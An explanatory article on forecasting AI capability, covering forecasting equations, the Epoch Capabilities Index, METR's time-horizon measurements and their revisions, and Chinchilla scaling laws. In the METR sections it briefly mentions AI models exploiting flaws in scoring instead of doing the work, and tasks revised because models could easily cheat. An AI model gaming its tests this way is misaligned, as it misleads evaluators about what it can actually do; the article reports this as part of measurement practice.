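# Forecasting AI Capability Trends and How Their Predictors Change Across Model Releases

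## How a forecast of AI capability is built

Forecasting AI capability means estimating how well future AI systems will perform, and when, from the record of existing ones. Forecasters score past models on a common scale, relate the scores to the date or to the resources that went into each model, such as computing power and data, and extrapolate that relationship. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the usual justification, as a best guess, that quantitative extrapolation of trends has a better historical record than intuition alone. However, the relationship changes as developers change how they build models, so a quantity that predicted scores well for one generation may predict them badly for the next.

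### What forecasters count

An AI model is a trained system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, built on a neural network, which is a large web of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between these units. A developer releases an AI model by letting outsiders use it, either by publishing the connection strengths for download or by offering access over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers also run AI models internally that outsiders may never see. Released models therefore lag somewhat behind what the laboratories can do.

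A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A well-known example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the tasks as a shared basis for comparing AI models. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because AI models soon reach the top of its scale and because a developer may have trained on the test questions (data contamination), which inflates the score. Forecasters therefore often use a broader measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the time horizon. The research organisation Epoch AI computes the ECI from many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI model completes at a given success rate.

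Developers train an AI model in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. They then refine the model in post-training. One post-training method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so people do not have to judge each one. Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

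Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

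Most forecasts concern the best AI model available rather than the average one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the standard rule for identifying frontier models, which includes an AI model if it scored strictly higher on release than every model released before it. A model that comes second is excluded, even if it is cheap and popular.

### The general equation

Much of the work in this field uses some version of one forecasting equation:

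score = a + b·log(compute) + c·log(data) + d·time + error

The first term, a, only sets the starting level. The coefficient b is the weight on training compute. Compute enters as a logarithm because scores have tended to rise by the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. For example, going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP adds as many points as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The coefficient c is likewise the weight on the quantity of training data. Because processing more data also takes more compute, c measures what extra data contribute at a given level of compute.

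The coefficient d is the number of points gained per year when compute and data stay fixed. The date doesn't itself improve a model, but it stands in for better network designs, cleaner data and better training procedures. These improvements have accumulated fairly steadily, and nobody has a direct yearly measure of them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) makes the same point about release dates. Its equations use either the date or compute but never both, so in those that use the date, the date also stands in for growing compute.

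The error term holds everything else, including noise in the benchmarks and the particular strengths of individual AI models. It can amount to about half a year of progress. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning AI models rises six ECI points a year, and GPT-4 (March 2023) sits about three points above it, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) sits nearly three points below.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a version of the equation without the data term. Their scale gives GPT-4 a score of 1.60 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, and the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. They found a time coefficient of 0.37 units a year, and their results imply a compute coefficient of about 0.12 (with natural logarithms). If compute grows fivefold in a year, it adds about 0.2 units. With the 0.37 units from a year of better methods, the total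 is 0.57, close to the observed pace.

The total is much firmer than the split. Suppose compute had grown exactly fivefold every year. Its logarithm would then be a straight line in time, and the equation would collapse to

score = a + (b·log 5 + d)·time + error

Past scores would then determine the sum in the brackets but not how much of it comes from compute and how much from better methods. Real compute growth is less regular, so the data give some information about the split, but Ho and colleagues warn that compute has grown and methods have improved so closely in step that their contributions are hard to separate. Using a different approach, they estimated a compute coefficient of 0.22 and a yearly gain from methods of 0.21. With fivefold compute growth, the total gain is again about 0.56 units a year. The two versions fit the past equally well, but if compute stopped growing, the first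 would predict a gain of 0.37 units a year and the second 0.21.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests another reason not to read d as a pure measure of new ideas. Much of the measured improvement in methods may come from rising compute budgets rather than from the passage of time. If so, d would also fall if compute growth slowed.

### Following the calendar or following the inputs

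The simplest forecast uses only the date, without compute or data. The forecaster draws a line through past scores and extends it. The best-known example is a chart by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. On this chart, the time horizon doubled about every seven months for years, and more recently every three to four. A 2026 feature in The Indian Express compares the chart to Moore's Law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip keeps doubling.

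Calendar extrapolation needs only dates and scores, which are nearly always public. It assumes that all the factors behind the trend will keep changing as they have, in the same combination, whether or not anyone knows what that combination is. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line this way to October 2028 and called the forecast naive. To show how it could fail, they noted that the same method applied in September 2024 would have given a forecast that was somewhat too low for the following year, because reasoning models were just arriving.

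Input-based prediction keeps the other terms in the equation. The forecaster first projects how much compute and data developers will use, then puts those projections into the equation. This allows for the inputs to behave differently in the future, but it adds a second forecasting problem and requires a strong assumption that the coefficients will stay the same at levels of compute nobody has yet tried.

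*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows how much the choice between extrapolating by date and by compute matters. It combines OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, with an equation in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Extrapolation by date predicts that AI models will complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but accounting for the slowdown delays this to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The result depends on the contestable assumption, which the paper states openly, that the search for better methods is limited by compute for experiments and not by research labour. This assumption rules out a future in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more chips.

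Tests on past data don't consistently favor forecasts based on inputs such as compute over forecasts based on release date, even though the inputs are the actual causes of capability. Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods by fitting each on earlier AI models and predicting later ones, using 38 models in all. Their best method started from the release date and missed frontier benchmark scores by 8.2 percentage points on average; the same method starting from compute missed by 10.5. When they predicted benchmark scores directly, without first estimating a general capability score, compute did slightly better than the date (11.9 against 12.5). Few of the 38 were frontier models, so these gaps are noisy. The date predicts well while compute keeps growing and methods keep improving, so a test on such a period can't show how well it would predict if one of them stalled, which is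 the case that matters most.

### How a predictor shifts

A forecasting equation that fitted well can go wrong in three ways, even if nobody made a mistake in fitting it.

The coefficient may change. The ECI rose by 6 points a year along the frontier of non-reasoning AI models and, according to Epoch AI, has risen by 14 points a year along the frontier of reasoning models. The coefficient on compute, b, could also change. Ho and colleagues consider a new method that increases the gain from each multiplication of compute. Such a method would help large training runs more than small ones, and an equation with a fixed b would not capture that difference.

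A factor that the equation leaves out may start to matter. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, so a forecaster could ignore post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

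A number in the dataset may also stop tracking what it was meant to measure. GPT-5 probably took less compute in its final training run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025. The usual training-compute figure covers only the final run and leaves out experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises. There is also no agreed way to count the compute of a large AI model that writes training material for a smaller one. Benchmark scores can have the same problem, for instance when contamination raises them without any gain in ability.

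In practice, the forecaster sees only that new AI models land away from the fitted line. GPT-5 beating GPT-4.5 with less compute is consistent with all of these explanations, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Refitting on recent releases corrects for a changed coefficient. It does little about a missing predictor, which someone has to measure first. If the measurements have become unreliable, refitting can make the forecast worse, because the new coefficient absorbs an error that may not recur.

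### Why the data are so few

Each release gives one observation, and a forecast of the frontier uses only the releases that set a record. This leaves few data points, even though Ho and colleagues built their scale from 1,324 benchmark results for 179 AI models. In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, 10 models set a record among non-reasoning models, beginning with GPT-4, and 13 set a record among reasoning models, ending with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Only 18 of these 23 set a record among all models, because five of the non-reasoning models appeared after a reasoning model had already scored higher. If all four coefficients of the general equation change once, at a date that also has to be estimated, there are nine unknowns to estimate from 18 data points.

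Even the count of 18 records overstates how much information the series contains. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro count as two records although their scores differ by less than half a point, and the same is true of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The next record after GPT-4 came nearly a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher, although the 90% interval around GPT-4's score spans more than nine points. The resulting forecasts are therefore imprecise. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models gives an ECI of 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176, a width equal to almost nine months of progress at the current rate.

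Developers also choose when the observations arrive. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have trained a larger GPT-5 but had little time to do so because of competition from other laboratories. Commercial decisions therefore partly determined both the date and the score of that data point. A burst of releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this in its study of acceleration by repeating the analysis with only the main numbered releases from three companies, and again with daily values interpolated between records. This corrects the weighting but adds no new observations.

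Developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier AI models, which is why Pimpale and colleagues used only release dates for their final forecasts. Outsiders can estimate the missing figures only roughly. Epoch AI labels the records in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. With the compute coefficients from Ho and colleagues, a tenfold error shifts the predicted score by 0.3 to 0.5 units, or roughly six to eleven months of frontier progress. When a developer has disclosed too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated training compute from benchmark scores. A forecaster who uses those estimates in the equation is partly predicting benchmark scores from the same scores.

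## Measuring capability on one scale across model releases

The general equation needs a score that means the same for GPT-4 in 2023 as for an AI model released three years later. The ECI and METR's time horizon are meant to provide one. Both depend on choices about tests and curves, and some of those choices change the measured trend even when the AI models stay the same.

### Why a single benchmark runs out

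A benchmark can distinguish AI models only while they get some of its tasks right and some wrong. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Similarly, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday common sense. A trend line through the scores on either benchmark would show no progress between the two models.

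Score gains also slow near the top of a benchmark for reasons unrelated to ability. Mistakes in the answer key put the highest achievable score below 100%, and the last few tasks tend to be the hardest. A straight line fitted to earlier scores will therefore overshoot later ones. Moving to a harder benchmark solves that problem but starts a new series, and a score of 40% on the new benchmark has no fixed relation to 40% on the old one.

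### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues put AI models and benchmarks on the same scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It predicts the score of an AI model m on a benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α determines how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The slope is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because an AI model that can do one of them can do nearly all of them.

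The curve accounts for saturation. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, an extra 0.1 units of capability raises a score from 50% to 60%, but only from 95% to 96.6%, a change that is easy to miss when scores are noisy.

The equation contains neither dates nor training compute, so the steady rise in capability that Ho and colleagues found was not built into the method.

The method estimates 255 unknown values from 1,324 scores: a capability for each of the 179 AI models, and a difficulty and slope for each of the 38 benchmarks. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A small penalty on large values, called regularization, keeps sparse data from producing extreme estimates.

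The scale still has no fixed zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change any prediction either. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same approach with rescaled units, so GPT-5's 2.65 on the paper's scale is not an ECI score.

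The method can compare two AI models that never took the same test. Suppose GPT-4 has taken only WinoGrande and GPT-5 has taken only a newer, harder benchmark. Two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and GPT-4.5, have taken both. The scores below are invented, but they reproduce the capabilities that Ho and colleagues published.

| AI model | WinoGrande | Harder benchmark | Resulting capability |
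|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.2% | not tested | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 21% | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | 89.0% | 30% | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 80% | 2.65 |

WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so inverting the logistic function gives a model's capability as the log-odds of its WinoGrande score, ln(score / (1 − score)). This is 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

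The scores of the two AI models that took both tests then determine the harder test's slope and difficulty. Their log-odds on it are −1.32 and −0.85, a difference of 0.48, while their capabilities differ by 0.12. The slope is 0.48 / 0.12, or about 4. GPT-4.5's log-odds are 0.85 below the level for a 50% score, which at a slope of 4 is 0.21 units of capability. Adding this to GPT-4.5's capability of 2.09 gives a difficulty of 2.30. GPT-5's score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which puts its capability 0.35 units above that difficulty, at 2.65. This is 1.05 units above GPT-4's.

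The result is fragile because it depends on so few links. If GPT-4.5 had scored 90% on WinoGrande instead of 89%, the same steps would put GPT-5 at 3.26. The full fit is more stable because many chains of shared tests connect most pairs of AI models, and Ho and colleagues dropped any AI model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit is still less reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few AI models score well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

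A single number per AI model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension behind the scores, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness".

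The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each skill counts in the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers can train directly for such tasks, so the index may rise faster than ability on work that is harder to check.

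### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than by how other AI models score on it. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable measured time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

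The AI model then attempts each task six times, working through software that lets it run commands and see the results. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the outcomes:

probability of success = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The coefficient β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of benchmark difficulty.

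The curve relating Claude Opus 4.5's success rate to task length can be recovered from two published numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. Going from 80% to 50% lowers the log-odds by 1.39, so each doubling of task length lowers them by 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. The curve then predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on sixteen-hour tasks. The 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. Measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could decide the result, which helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

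The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model takes to do them. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first set of tasks. Among tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

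### How new tasks changed the trend

METR later replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an AI model could easily cheat. METR published results from both versions. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
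| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

The measured pace since 2023 rose from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold a year, although the AI models themselves had not changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR also re-estimated fewer models, so the two lines aren't fitted to exactly the same set of models. It had changed its testing software too, but attributed only a small part of the difference to that.

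The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this is too lenient a test of whether the change was only noise. The interval describes how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share most of their tasks. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different underlying trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had carried over the three oldest estimates unchanged.

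Adding more long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for the best AI models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, 26 of the 31 long tasks rely on estimated human times. The intervals come from randomly resampling tasks and runs, which treats those times as correct, so an error shared by all the estimates would not widen them.

The improvement did not last long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that range covers about sixteen months of progress. To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI model mostly fails,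 but Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. Many curves therefore fit the results about equally well but cross 50% at very different task lengths.

Small decisions in the analysis matter more under these conditions. Correcting a mistake in METR's regularization lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

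Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks have run out only at the 50% mark, and that they can still measure plenty of progress at 80% or 95% success. This is a good reason to follow the 80% horizon, which depends on shorter tasks whose human completion times are easier to measure. The 80% horizon is less useful for comparing the best AI models on long tasks.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later, is obviously better. The criticism is fair when someone compares just two points on the chart. But overlapping intervals exaggerate the doubt about which model is ahead, because both did largely the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would have raised both horizons together. The growth in horizons over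 several years is also far larger than any of the intervals.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a broader set of measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research. They use both the time horizon and a new index, the MCI, which has its own modelling method.

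The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but AI models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, AI models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

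The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Timing a person on a task that takes several weeks is expensive even once, so METR relies more on estimated times for longer tasks. Scoring is also difficult when it requires judgement. A computer can check whether a program runs, but an expert has to decide whether a research idea was worth pursuing, and the answer may take months to emerge. Reinforcement learning works best where checking is automatic, so AI models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. A trend based only on those tasks will tend to overstate progress on others.

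### Converting one scale into the other

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the AI models that had both measures and checked it on the others. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks generally accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. The formula gives a horizon of just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's own figures. The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in capability (ln 2 / 3.69), whether from one minute to two or from one day to two.

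Growth rates give a rough conversion between public ECI points and horizon doublings. Frontier reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year, one doubling corresponds to about five points. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the same figure can serve as a rule of thumb for the 80% horizon. With the 89-day doubling time since 2024, a period closer to that of the reasoning models, one doubling would correspond to 3.4 points.

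The difference grows quickly in a long forecast. A gain of 20 ECI points makes the horizon 16 times as long at five points per doubling, and almost 60 times as long at 3.4. Any gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work also affects the converted horizons. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly exceed what AI models manage in real research.

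### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

A ten-point ECI gain does not necessarily represent the same increase in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top. In the logistic equation, each point adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark, but there is no evidence that equal increases in log-odds are equal increases in ability. The scores rank the models, and another scale could keep that ranking while widening some gaps between models and narrowing others.

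Whether progress appears to accelerate depends partly on the scale. Ho and colleagues' scores rise by 0.68 between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024), then by 0.37 between o1 and GPT-5 (August 2025). The annual rate therefore increases from 0.39 to 0.56 units, or by 43%. If the logarithm of the score were the right measure of ability, the increase would be only 11%, even though the three models would stay in the same order. The time horizon has the same problem, since steady doubling looks like constant progress on a logarithmic chart but like acceleration on a chart in hours.

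The time horizon, unlike the capability score, is measured in a unit that exists outside the statistics, and its logarithm rises almost linearly with that score. Both measures also started rising faster in 2024. But both rely on automatically scored tests, many of which involve code or mathematics. If developers began to train harder for such tests, both measures would speed up together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

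Many forecasts concern events, such as whether an AI model will score 50% on a particular benchmark by a given date, and the outcome is the same whichever scale is used to measure capability. The scale still affects the forecast, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so extending a straight line on each gives different dates for reaching the target. Past data can help decide which extrapolation predicts better. They cannot establish that the pace of improvement doubled regardless of scale, so a forecaster who says it doubled should name the scale.

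### Whether METR's tasks and people are typical

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human completion times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR's original paper supports the objection about tasks by listing systematic differences from real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes seldom carry a heavy penalty.

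METR accepts much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in a familiar job. It also found that AI models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of anyone's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research in October 2026, well after METR had measured a 12-hour horizon.

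This criticism affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's testers take twice as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time is still right. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons.

This defence fails if the error changes with task length, and the thin data on long tasks make that a real weakness. If the times for long tasks are double what they should be and those for short tasks are correct, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would fall to 160, while GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would not change. The 6.5 doublings between them would become 5.5, and the doubling time would be 18% longer. Such an error would change the measured pace of growth but would not eliminate the growth, so Witkin's conclusion that the chart shows almost nothing goes too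 far. The thin data are still a serious problem for forecasts about month-long tasks, which extend the line from the part of the scale where METR has the fewest measured human times.

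## Training compute and data as predictors of capability

Training compute has a longer record as a predictor than any other input in the general equation. Laboratories used it to plan training runs before outsiders used it to forecast the capability of frontier models. It predicts well as long as developers hold their methods fixed. Models trained with the same amount of compute get quite different scores across developers, and before and after the arrival of reasoning models.

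### The scaling law for pre-training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

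L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about C = 6ND FLOP, or six operations per parameter for each token.

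The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

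The main finding has survived, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the parameter counts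 and found that correcting them does not meaningfully change the main results.

The table applies the corrected formula to the two real AI models and to four hypothetical ones.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| Same compute, smaller network | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.031 |
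| 10 × compute, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 |
| 10 × compute, all on parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.929 |
| 100 × compute, split evenly | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 |

Training with ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or under 3%. The percentage is small because most of the loss is the fixed floor E. The part above the floor falls by a third. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.035. The original constants predict a drop of 0.067 for the first tenfold increase, about a quarter more, so the fitting error affects forecasts as well as training plans.

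The split of compute between parameters and data also affects predicted loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.026 lower than Gopher's, with hardly any extra compute. A tenfold increase in compute lowers predicted loss by twice as much.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not directly tell a forecaster whether an AI model can fix a bug or solve an equation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled this gap using about 100 public AI models instead of training their own. They assume that compute produces a few general abilities, and that these abilities determine the score on any particular benchmark. Written for scores rather than errors, their equations are

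S = θ_f · log(C) + ν_f

log-odds of the score = β · S + α

S is the AI model's ability. The subscript f stands for its family, a group of AI models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. θ_f is the ability a family gains each time compute rises by a given factor, and ν_f is the family's starting level. Both differ between families. β and α depend only on the benchmark. The log-odds give the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI.

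Ruan and colleagues measured S with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between AI models, then the combination that captures the most of what is left, and so on. They applied it to 77 models from 21 families, all with pre-training only. The first component, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% of the variation. A second component, weighted towards mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflects programming, raised the total to about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

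Because S comes from benchmark scores, the method also works for AI models whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to AI models weaker than GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks to accurately predict its performance on multi-step agent tasks. An AI model that doesn't exist yet has no such scores, so a forecaster has to estimate S from the model's planned compute and a guess at its family's efficiency.

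### Why one compute coefficient misleads

Suppose that in two families, ten times more compute adds one unit of log-odds, but family B needs only a tenth of family A's compute for the same score. Family A has AI models at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, with log-odds of 0 and 1. Family B reaches the same scores at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. A single line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.5, half the true value, because the more efficient family was trained with less compute. If family B had trained at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP instead, its log-odds would be 3 and 4, and the slope would be 1.4. The pooled slope depends on which developers trained the largest AI models.

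*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reduces this problem by allowing for differences between developers and between release periods. It covers 809 AI models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, enough to raise it from 50% to 69%. DeepSeek is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as small developers, and Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient. Among AI models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

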